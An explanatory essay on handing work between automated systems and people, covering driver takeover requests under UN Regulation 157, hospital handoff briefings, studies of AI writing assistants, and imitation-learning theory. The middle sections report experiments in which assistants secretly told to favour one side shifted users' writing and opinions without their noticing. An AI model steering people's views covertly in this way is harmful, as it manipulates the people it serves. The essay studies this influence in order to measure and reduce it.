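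It isn't clear that a car could follow their advice, because they classified the city differently in each experiment. They treated it as simple in the first because speeds were low, and as complex in the second because there was more traffic. They also recommend short time budgets and head-down displays for hazards in simple surroundings. That is hard to reconcile with their own results, since the head-up display gave its clearest gain in speed in simple surroundings.

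Drivers given 12 seconds of warning did not look at the mirrors, road signs or speedometer significantly more than drivers given 4 seconds. A longer warning gives people the chance to understand what is happening on the road, but they may not use it, or may not know what to look for.

Briefly explaining why the car is asking the driver to take over might help the driver respond correctly. In the Department for Transport experiment, the right response depended on the reason for the request. Drivers approaching roadworks had to slow down, while drivers leaving a traffic jam had to speed up. After the request, drivers looked mostly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked the mirrors. Some looked to the car's display for information, and the department suggests that it should give clearer details about each request.

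A message such as "Roadworks, 50 mph" would provide part of comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, but the driver would still have to find the van in the next lane. Most experiments with richer displays have found benefits, but some found none and a few found harm, possibly because drivers had too much to take in. Drivers also have to look away from the road to read an explanation.

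### If nobody responds

United Nations Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. It calls the takeover request a *transition demand*. If the car can foresee an event it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop safely before that point without the driver's help. Anything playing on the car's own screens pauses immediately. Within 4 seconds, the signal must escalate and include something the driver can feel.

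If the driver has still not taken over after 10 seconds, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre sooner.

The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h. At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at the normal limit then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car has to issue the request more than half a kilometre before a foreseeable event.

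Ten seconds is enough for most people to take the controls, although some in the Department for Transport experiment took longer. It is less likely to be enough for understanding the traffic, which took some people 12 seconds or more in both Lu and colleagues' clips and the insurers' experiment. A driver can therefore take over within the 10-second limit without knowing what is in the next lane.

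But a driver who takes 14 seconds instead of 10 takes over a car that is braking in its own lane with its hazard lights on, not one that has crashed. Experiments in which the car reaches a wreck when the time budget runs out are therefore harsher than the situation the regulation aims for, and their results cannot show by themselves that 10 seconds is too short. It matters more how often drivers would let the manoeuvre begin, because a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it.

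Pausing the car's own screens doesn't stop what is running on a phone. In the Department for Transport experiment, many people could not turn off their game of Tetris properly. The game kept playing music from the passenger seat while they drove, and they kept glancing at it or tried again to switch it off.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice of it on 28 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object. So as of December 2026, Regulation 157 is still the UN rule for lane-keeping systems.

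Regulation 185 would rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a *safety case* (a documented argument that the system is safe enough), according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A manufacturer that had to justify its own warning time would need evidence about slow drivers and missed requests, which an average takeover time does not provide.

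The program that drafts letters can wait, as long as it never sends an unfinished letter. It can also give the woman a fuller explanation than a driver would have time to use.

### A note for the next person

Hospitals have tested what a good briefing is worth. When doctors change shifts, the incoming doctor takes over patients whose treatment is already under way. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied this on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They taught junior doctors to cover five points, whose initials form the name I-PASS:

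- illness severity, or how worried the next doctor should be
- a patient summary
- an action list
- situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might happen and what to do if it does
- synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the plan and asks questions

The researchers compared the six months before the programme with the six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions in all. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed, at 3.0 before and 2.8 after, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. The spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

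Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. However, the study did not randomly assign hospitals to the programme, so something else may have improved over the same period. The programme also included workshops, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to change habits, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the five points.

Still, the format transfers easily to a half-written letter. A useful note would contain the goal, the work done, the reason for stopping and the choices still open. For the letter to the cousin, it might look like this:

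- Goal: answer your cousin's letter, which asks to borrow £2,000 by June.
- Work done: three paragraphs about the photographs, the children and the roof. Nothing so far promises or refuses the money.
- Reason for stopping: your old letters give little guidance on loans. A promise and a refusal were almost equally likely.
- Open choices: whether to lend, how much, on what terms, and whether to settle it in this letter.

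The second line saves her from searching the draft for an accidental promise. The third shows that the program lacks evidence about her wishes, so she needs to make a decision. If it had stopped because it couldn't find the date of the cousin's visit, she would only need to look up the date. The program should base the third line on the probabilities it recorded when it stopped, because a language model that has to explain itself afterwards can produce a plausible reason unrelated to the real one.

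In I-PASS, the incoming doctor also restates the plan, which exposes misunderstandings before they do harm. The note lacks this step, but the woman could do something similar by typing her decision in one sentence before she continues the letter.

But the note can steer her as the draft can, because the program decides which facts to include and which choices to list. If the last line had been "agree or refuse", she might not have thought of lending half, or of phoning to ask what the money was for. Calling a refusal an "apology" would imply that she had something to apologise for. The hospital results don't settle this worry, because Starmer and colleagues counted errors, and there is no correct answer to the cousin.

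Leaving out the note wouldn't remove the problem, since she would still have three affectionate paragraphs in front of her. A note can even counter their influence by pointing out that a refusal will seem harsher after them. The first two lines are fairly safe, because she can check them against the two letters. The list of choices is the riskiest part, because she can't easily tell what it leaves out.

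The order in which she sees things may therefore matter as much as the wording. The program could show her the cousin's letter first, ask what she wants to do, and only then show the note and the draft. This would take longer, and some people would skip it, but it would give her a decision of her own to compare with the draft.

A designer could test this by giving people the same half-finished letters and randomly assigning them to receive no note, a note at the start, or a note after they have stated their decision. A fourth group would write the whole letter alone. If 70 per cent of people refuse when they write alone and 55 per cent refuse with a note, the experiment would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The fourth group would take the most time, because those people write every word themselves. Without it, the designer could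 tell that a note changes people's answers but not whether it brings them closer to what they would have written alone.

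## Measuring how the machine's unfinished work steers the person

The letter to the cousin stops before the yes or no, so it can influence the woman's answer only through its tone and the subjects it covers. Very few experiments have tested this influence directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who accept or reject a program's suggestions as they type, or who correct work a program has finished.

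### Reading, agreeing, elaborating

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the influence works. The researchers asked 19 people to write a short opinion piece about social media's effect on society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant proposed a continuation at the cursor. The researchers had told the assistant to argue for one side, but the writers learned this only at the end. Straight after writing, each person watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

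In the replays, writers repeatedly stopped to think, saw a suggestion appear, and read it instead of finishing the thought. They then checked whether they agreed with it, which is much easier than working out what to say. If they kept it, they edited it to sound like themselves and added examples from their own lives. One writer accepted two sentences about social media connecting people, found them too generic, and then used personal experience to explain why the point the assistant had suggested was true.

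Writers did not need to agree strongly with a suggestion to follow it. Another writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Even rejected suggestions affected the writing, since some writers argued against points they might never have raised otherwise. Most writers still felt in control because they could delete anything they wanted, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

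To see whether this held on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. People wrote without AI in 462 sessions, and in the rest they had an assistant that either praised or criticised social media. The researchers sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or news. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when the researchers counted only the text that people typed themselves.

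Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 3.97 times the odds is not 3.97 times the chance. If a writer had a 10 per cent chance of mentioning loneliness, multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise it to about 31 per cent, and the smaller figure would raise it to about 15 per cent. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it in the essay, and the person had typed 1.95 of them. A designer who counted only accepted words would therefore miss nearly half of the extra text.

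These figures probably overstate the effect of a single suggestion. The assistant continued whatever the person had just typed, so someone who had begun a sentence about addiction would get suggestions about addiction, and might have written about it anyway. Bhat and colleagues say that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is safer, because the experimenters decided which assistant each person had. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant in the original experiment were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

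The assistant was also unusual because it ran on an older model, based on GPT-3, and frequently interrupted writers to promote a single opinion. A program that tries to imitate the woman isn't designed to promote an opinion. However, several writers accepted the assistant's sentences because they admired the prose, and newer models write better prose.

### When opinions move too

The assistant's steering seems to affect people's opinions as well as their wording, so editing the text may not fully correct it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. In both experiments, the attitudes people reported after writing moved towards the assistant's position.

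In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they started. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested text.

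The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could follow how each person changed. The topics included the death penalty and fracking. People with the assistant moved towards its side, unlike those without it. Telling participants that the assistant was biased made no difference, whether before or after they wrote. A warning may fail because people don't think it applies to what they are reading. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

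Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not establish why opinions moved. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or simply had one side's arguments fresher in mind. The reason matters for a handover. If people infer their opinions from their own writing, three paragraphs by a program should affect them less than three they wrote themselves. If the effect depends only on which arguments are fresh, it shouldn't matter who wrote the paragraphs.

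Steering can also affect decisions about money, which is closer to the woman's problem. University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?* describes an experiment in which evaluators wrote about a job candidate called either Jennifer or John, with an AI suggesting words. When the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, evaluators offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary than John. When the suggestions described her as analytical and confident, most of the gap disappeared, even though nobody had argued with the evaluators about pay.

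### How much of the machine's text survives

The simplest way to measure steering is to count how much of the machine's text the person keeps. Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, did this with 27 creative writers, who each spent about an hour on a short story and could ask GPT-3.5 for either a fluent continuation or a deliberately rough text that strung together four unrelated ideas so that nobody could use it unedited.

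| Measure | Fluent text | Rough text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's words left in the final story | 60% | 16% |
| Similarity of meaning to the original (1 = the same) | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Insertions and deletions per suggestion | 444 | 795 |

Part of the difference comes from the format, because a writer who kept one of the four rough ideas word for word and deleted the other three would score about 25 per cent. But the writers also made nearly twice as many edits to the rough text, and more of them said they felt a need to rewrite it.

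Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, built a system that drafts tenders (formal bids for contracts) and compared one of its drafts for a real tender with the version that a professional editor submitted. The editor kept 1.2 per cent of the system's wording in the median answer. The mean was 8.7 per cent, because the editor kept between a fifth and a half of the wording in 9 of the 44 answers. The system had left placeholders where prices were needed, which is a small deferral, and the editor wrote all of the pricing text.

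The draft looks more influential when measured by the share of the editor's own answer text that also appeared in it. That share was about 20.5 per cent, mostly technical description. Yu and colleagues conclude that the draft served as scaffolding. Their data come from one tender, and nobody wrote the same bid without a draft, so we cannot tell whether the editor would have organised it differently alone.

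The gap between 60 per cent and 1.2 per cent is probably due in large part to what each person knew. The story writers had no facts to get right. In a separate tender, Yu and colleagues compared the system's answers with a bid that people had written without it, and traced 68 per cent of the shortcomings to information the system had never received. The woman is more like the editor, because she knows whether the cousin repaid the last loan and the program may not have that information.

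A more basic weakness of counting words is that a person can replace every word of a draft and keep its direction. Some of Zhou and Sterman's writers did roughly this when they kept the idea of a suggestion but rewrote it in their own style. People may also write whatever the machine left out. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people and an AI wrote scenarios about policy risks together. The AI supplied most of the structure and physical detail, while the people supplied feelings and used "I" and "me" much more. Their text was easy to tell apart from the AI's, but they may have written about feelings because the AI had already covered the rest.

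### Correcting work that is already there

Where a task has right answers, researchers can check whether the machine's work makes people more likely to repeat its mistakes. Berzak, Huang and colleagues checked this for grammatical annotation in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). Their annotators marked each word's part of speech, which other word it depended on, and how. In "you need help", for instance, a program had marked "help" as a verb, and the annotator changed it to a noun. Projects that build such data often have people correct the output of a parser, a program that analyses grammar, because this is faster than annotating from scratch.

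Five trained students worked on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, a second corrected that student's work, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students making corrections didn't know whether an analysis came from a person or a program. The corrections produced three answer keys for the same sentences, and the researchers scored both parsers against each.

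| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the answer key based on human annotation, but each scored clearly better against a key made by correcting its own output. On average, a parser appeared to make about 36 per cent fewer errors when scored against its own corrected output. This apparent improvement arose because the correctors had left alone many parser choices that people working from a human annotation did not make.

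Some of those choices could be legitimate alternatives, so Berzak and colleagues had the remaining student judge the disagreements without knowing the sources. Where the keys disagreed about which word another depended on, the judges preferred the human-based version 64 per cent of the time over Turbo's key and 61 per cent over RBG's. The preference rose to nearly 80 per cent where a corrector had approved a choice that only one parser had proposed, and was much weaker where both parsers had made the same choice. A designer could therefore run a second, different program on the same task and highlight the parts of the prefix where the two disagree.

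The students did not know who had produced the analysis, so its influence on them must have come from its content. That makes this result one of the most useful for thinking about handovers, although the students were correcting short, finished analyses rather than continuing unfinished work.

Doctors can also miss errors in text drafted by AI. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians left the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Ninety per cent said the drafts were trustworthy.

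The simulation had no group that replied without a draft, so it doesn't show how many of the errors physicians would have made unaided. Clinicians at work also seem less willing to rely on drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. They could ignore a draft and write their own reply, but someone who takes over halfway has less freedom to start again, especially if part of the work has already been sent.

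### From suggestions to a single handover

In a handover, the letter-writer sees the program's text once, so it has fewer chances to influence her than autocomplete had with Bhat and colleagues' writers, who saw suggestions at nearly every pause. The text also doesn't interrupt her, because she wasn't composing anything when the notification arrived. But this means she has no half-formed idea of her own to return to, whereas the writers with autocomplete had at least chosen their opening words.

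The default also differs, because the three paragraphs stay in the text unless the woman deletes them, whereas a suggestion is added only if the writer accepts it. If people tend to leave things as they are, a prefix should steer her more than a suggestion of the same length. But the prefix is also text that someone else has finished, like the list of arguments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found less influential than live suggestions, so it might steer her less. Nobody can say in advance which tendency is stronger, so a designer shouldn't use the half-point shift in opinion or the 3.97-fold odds as estimates for a handover. The order of events is probably the same in both cases, with the woman reading before she thinks, checking whether she disagrees with the paragraphs, and then building on what she keeps.

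Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022), in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, tested something closer to a takeover. Participants typed an opening sentence on a phone, and GPT-2 continued the text at one word per second. They could stop it at any time, edit, and restart it. Eighteen people wrote birthday greetings and holiday messages with this system, with a list of suggested phrases, and with no AI. They edited more with continuous generation than with the list, but felt less like the author. Participants chose when to step in, though, so these were interruptions rather than deferrals.

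The closest study of continuation is *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Short stories passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw only the writing prompt and the work passed on to them from earlier stages, and knew that work might have come from a person or an AI. In some chains people did every stage, in others GPT-4 Turbo did, and in the rest people took one role and the AI took the others.

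Li and colleagues measured how much stories on the same prompt differed, on a scale where identical stories score 0. All-human chains scored 0.53 and all-AI chains 0.19, although readers rated the AI stories as more creative. Adding a person to an AI chain made the stories more varied. People who wrote the plan or made the revisions added much more variety than people who wrote a draft from the AI's plan, but having a person make the revisions also made the stories somewhat less creative.

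The comparison between planning and drafting suggests that working from the AI's plan limited what the writers contributed. Five stages of AI work followed a human plan and only four followed a human draft, so one would expect the draft to have more effect on the final text. It had less, even though the instructions encouraged writers to add their own ideas. But there were only about 24 chains of each kind, and the AI's revisions may have removed what was unusual in a draft more easily than what was unusual in a plan.

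The revisers are a more hopeful case, because they received a nearly finished story and still made it less like the others. They also made the final changes, as the woman does with her letter. In the all-human chains, people often dropped or transformed what they had received, whereas the AI mostly paraphrased. One reviser received a draft about a young man asleep on a bench, which had little to do with the prompt, and turned it into a story about an AI's first experience of waking up in a body. Readers' rating of the story rose from 3.75 to 5.75 out of 7. That reviser was working on another person's text, and Li and colleagues did not test whether people revise a machine's text as boldly.

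### Separating the words from their author

A prefix could steer the woman because of what it contains or because of who she thinks wrote it, and designers need to know which. If the content steers her, the program has to write different words, or fewer, but if her belief about the author does, changing how the interface describes the draft might be enough. Believing that a machine wrote the draft could make people defer to it, if they think the machine is competent, or could make them less hesitant to delete it than they would be with a friend's draft.

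In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a simpler task and found that both the content of another judgment and the label giving its source affected people's bias. People judged whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy on average, then saw another judgment of the same faces. It came from either an AI that leaned towards "sad" or other people, and the experimenters labelled the source either correctly or as the opposite. Over time, people who saw correctly labelled AI judgments became more biased themselves, while people who saw correctly labelled human judgments did not. When the label was false, bias grew in both cases, but less than with the correctly labelled AI.

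Nobody appears to have done the same with a half-finished letter. An experiment could ask people to reply to a request for a loan, giving most of them either a warm or a brisk opening that stops before the answer. The experimenters would tell a third of the people given each opening that they had written it themselves, a third that another participant had, and a third that a program had. A seventh group would start from a blank page.

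Comparing two openings matters because any opening might change people's answers, if only by saving them effort. Steering would then be the difference between the answers people give after the warm text and after the brisk one. Suppose 55 per cent refuse the loan after the warm opening and 70 per cent after the brisk one. If this 15-point gap stays the same whoever people think wrote the opening, the wording is responsible. If the gap is 15 points when people believe they wrote the opening themselves but close to zero when they believe a program did, they are standing by what they think they have already said and don't feel bound by the machine's text. The blank-page group shows which opening, if either, leaves people near the answer they would have given alone.

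It is hard to persuade people that they wrote something they didn't. The experimenters could ask each participant to write a dozen quick openings, wait several weeks, and then mix the test openings in with real ones from the first session. They would then ask participants who they thought had written each text, and explain the deception. Some participants would have noticed it. Removing them would leave a group that is unusually trusting or forgetful, so the main result should include everyone. Even if most participants noticed, the comparison between another person's text and a program's would still be valid, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

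Participants' answers should also affect their pay. A participant loses nothing by promising £2,000 to an imaginary cousin, so anyone who agrees to lend could have part of their payment given to another participant. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) found that rewards change how people treat a machine's text. In two trials with 200 and 400 people, those who could earn a bonus for originality copied less of the AI's text than those who could earn one for technical quality, though they kept using the AI.

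The experiment would need about 320 people in each group, or roughly 2,240 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a label changes the gap by 15 points. That is twice as many per group as a simple comparison of 55 and 70 per cent would need, because a difference between two gaps combines the random error of four groups instead of two. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many people. Asking each person to answer several letters would reduce the number of people needed.

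### What to record

The main outcome is the decision, and it is better to compare the whole spread of answers because an average can hide changes. Suppose that when people start from a blank page, 70 per cent refuse, 20 per cent lend part of the money and 10 per cent lend all of it. After the warm opening, the figures are 55, 25 and 20. The differences are 15, 5 and 10 points, and half their sum is 15, so at least 15 people in 100 must have answered differently because of the opening. The true number could be higher, since some people may have switched from refusing to lending while others did the reverse.

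The other measures show how the decision came about:

- **Text kept.** The share of the opening that survives, and the number of edits, as Zhou and Sterman counted them.
- **Topics taken up.** How much of the person's own text deals with subjects that the opening introduced, compared with how often the blank-page group raises them unprompted.
- **Variety.** How much the letters differ from one another. People can all drift towards the same kind of letter without the rate of refusal changing.
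- **Second thoughts.** Whether people, asked a week later with only the cousin's letter in front of them, would give the same answer.

The comparison in the second of these is essential because the woman's program learned from her old letters, so her sentences will resemble its sentences whether or not she has read them. *Inspiration through Observation* (2021) dealt with this by having the same people write sentences before and after seeing machine-written examples, and measuring the similarity to the examples both times, since only the increase can count as influence.

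Asking people whether the opening influenced them is also useful, mainly for finding out how wrong they are. Most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants denied any influence even as their opinions shifted. The time people spend reading the opening is also worth logging, because it lengthens the handover whether or not the opening influences them.

### Rough drafts and hidden drafts

Warnings did not work, so the remedy probably has to change what the person sees or when they see it.

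The program could leave notes too rough to keep ("thank her for the photographs, ask about the roof") instead of three finished paragraphs. Zhou and Sterman's results suggest that the woman would then write most of the words herself. She would also do more work, which the program was partly meant to save her. Rough text is a better remedy for borrowed wording than for borrowed ideas, because some of the story writers took ideas from rough suggestions without keeping any of the original words. The notes may therefore still determine what she writes about.

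Another option is to hide the prefix until the person has made a plan. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people contributed more variety when they planned than when they wrote from an AI's plan. Science News reports that Mor Naaman, who worked on both the Bhat and the Williams-Ceci studies, turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Zhou and Sterman built a similar delay into their editor, which offered no suggestions for the first 15 minutes or until the writer had produced 150 words.

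Planning or answering first does not fully protect people from being steered by an AI's work. Jo and Raghavan gave everyone in their story-writing trial up to five minutes to brainstorm before any AI was available. Those who were then given the AI moved away from its drafts as they worked, but their stories still ended up more alike than those of people who wrote alone. Glickman and Sharot's participants had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and when the two differed, they switched to the AI's about a third of the time. People who saw no other answer changed their own only 4 per cent of the time.

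A plan the writer makes before seeing the program's partial draft may also not fit that draft. If she decides on a brief refusal and then finds three affectionate paragraphs, she has to cut them, rewrite them or soften the refusal, and softening it is the least work. The program could make cutting or rewriting easier by offering to shorten its paragraphs to suit her plan. It could also show two different openings side by side. Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives because a single polished text looks like the obvious way to continue.

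A designer can hide the machine's unfinished work from the person only when nothing depends on it yet. A driver can't plan a manoeuvre without seeing which lane the car is in, and a doctor can't unsend the first half of a reply. In the letter example, where hiding is possible, the designer could count how often the woman's final answers differ from her plans, and in which direction. Some changes will be improvements, because the draft may remind her of something she had forgotten. If nearly all of them are from refusing to lend to agreeing, the draft is probably steering her.

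## Why an action after a takeover is not a clean sample of the demonstrator

Training on the woman's answer to her cousin as if it came from one of her old letters assumes she would have given the same answer if she had written the first three paragraphs herself. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) state this assumption formally in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and their proofs show what a designer loses when the assumption fails.

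Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the task restarts, so the damage from a mistake doesn't last. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for tasks that never restart, such as dealing with a client who will leave for good after a bad mistake.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Their imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, each a guess at how the demonstrator behaves. Each candidate has a prior weight, the probability that it is the true policy before any data arrive. At every step, the imitator does the following:

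1. It updates the weights, using only actions that the demonstrator chose. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to each of those actions, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps the top ones. A candidate stays in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate above it. The designer chooses α, a small number.
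3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, because the candidates disagree. With the probability left over, the imitator sends a query and the demonstrator chooses the action.

Suppose the program has three candidates for what the woman does about the loan, and α is 0.05.

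| Candidate | Weight | Refuse | Lend part | Lend all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 0.39 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| C | 0.01 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Lowest of A and B | | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Candidate C drops out because its weight is below 0.05. The program then has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, a 20 per cent chance of lending part of the money, a 10 per cent chance of lending all of it and a 20 per cent chance of asking her. If it asks and she refuses, A's weight rises to 0.68 and B's falls to 0.32. If the program refuses without asking, the weights don't change, because its own action is no evidence about her.

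The program defers because candidates A and B disagree, not because the decision is a close call. If both candidates gave even odds to a promise and a refusal, the program would choose between them at random without deferring. That copies her policy faithfully, but few people would want a program to make a £2,000 decision at random. A designer who wants the program to defer on every important choice has to add a rule for it.

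### What the theorems promise

Theorem 1 limits the queries. If θ is the probability of a query at a given step, |A| the number of possible actions and w the prior weight of the true policy, then over an unlimited number of steps

expected total of θ³ ≤ |A| × (24 / w + 12) / α³

The right-hand side is finite, so queries must become rarer and rarer, though they may never stop. Cohen and colleagues first bound the sum of the squared disagreements between candidates on the choices the imitator observes. The imitator observes a choice only with probability θ, which adds a third factor and produces the cube.

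The theorem's limit is extremely loose. In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator sent an average of 487 queries per run, and no client ever left. If the half-million candidates start with equal weights, the limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem proves that the queries fade but not when.

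In a hard case, the imitator can also keep querying for a long time. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the online announcement of the result, imagined many candidates, each wrong about a single, different decision. With a thousand such candidates, the imitator might have to query at a thousand decisions. Cohen agreed but thought the situation far-fetched, since most wrong candidates would make many mistakes early on.

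By Theorem 2, the true policy stays in the top set throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. In the travel agency, where α was 10⁻¹⁴, the chance that it drops out is at most about five in a billion. By Theorem 3, if it stays, the imitator's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. Both theorems require the true policy to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

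Theorems 4 and 5 compare whole courses of events under the imitator with those that would occur if the demonstrator acted throughout. Theorem 4 bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence after t steps grows no faster than t to the power of two-thirds, so the average per step falls towards zero. Theorem 5 shows that if an event, such as a client walking out, would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator, although the guarantee is considerably weaker.

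Only these last two theorems need a *fair demonstrator*. Under Definition 11 of the paper, a demonstrator is fair if, given the same past actions, the probability of their next action does not depend on the *query record*, the log of whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose each past action. The environment must also be fair, meaning that an action has the same effect whoever chose it.

The first three theorems don't require fairness because a policy may depend on the whole history, which includes the query record. If the woman answers one way after her own paragraphs and another way after the program's, she is still following a definite policy, and the imitator can converge to it. But if the designer lists only candidate policies that ignore the query record, her true policy is missing from the imitator's list, and even the first three theorems no longer apply.

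A fair demonstrator can still be easy to influence. The woman may soften her answer after three affectionate paragraphs and still be fair, as long as she would soften it just as much if she had written them herself.

### One opening, two authors

Suppose the woman also gets offers of freelance work, and some of her replies open with "How kind of you to think of me". She goes on to decline the offer 90 per cent of the time when she wrote that opening herself, but 50 per cent of the time when the program wrote it and then deferred to her. The text is identical in both cases, so she is not a fair demonstrator, and a program trained on labels from takeovers learns to decline 50 per cent of the time after that opening.

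This can happen even if the program's words have no influence on her at all. Suppose she declines half of all offers and makes up her mind before she starts to write. She uses the kind opening in 45 per cent of her refusals, to cushion them, and in 5 per cent of her acceptances. Out of 1,000 offers:

| | She writes the whole reply | The program writes the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Kind opening | 250 replies, 225 decline (90%) | 250 replies, 125 decline (50%) |
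| Any other opening | 750 replies, 275 decline (37%) | 750 replies, 375 decline (50%) |
| All replies | 500 decline | 500 decline |

When she writes the opening herself, she has already decided, so it reflects her decision, but the program writes its opening without knowing what she will decide. A program that learned from her takeovers would decline the right number of offers, but it would write 125 replies that open like a refusal and then accept, where she would have written 25.

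Alternatively, she may decline 90 per cent of all offers, however she opens her reply, but be swayed into accepting when a warm opening is already on the screen. The program would then learn to accept jobs she doesn't want. Among replies with a warm opening, it would accept five times as many as she would.

The takeover labels are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot tell from them which is happening. The two cases differ in how often she declines when she writes alone, counting every offer and not only those that got a kind opening.

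If the problem comes from the plan of the person taking over, the designer can partly fix it by recording that plan. The designer can have her type her decision in one sentence before she sees the draft, and keep that sentence in the logged history. The program can then learn what she writes when she has decided to decline.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

The missing plan also causes errors in the reverse case, when a program has learned from complete letters and then continues a letter of its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A program that watches the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the opened box always holds the prize.

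The program then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it will predict with certainty that box 1 holds the prize, even though the chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

In the notation of causal inference, the woman's replies look like this:

P(decline | kind opening) = 0.9

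P(decline | do(kind opening)) = 0.5

The *do* means that somebody else put the opening there, so the opening carries no information about her reasons. If a program writes the kind opening at random and then predicts a 90 per cent chance of a refusal, it is mistakenly treating its own sentence as evidence of what she wants.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version, in which a program repeatedly chose one of five options. The program imitated an expert who knew the best option and chose it 60 per cent of the time. In the three printed runs where the program treated its own choices as evidence, it found the best option in one run and mostly repeated a wrong one in the other two. In the three where it learned only from the results of its choices, it settled on the best option each time.

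Engineers have seen the same repetition in self-driving cars. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call it latching and list earlier reports of it in steering, braking and acceleration in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. A human driver who is braking has usually seen a reason to brake, so a system trained on human driving learns that braking tends to continue. If it brakes by chance, it may keep braking.

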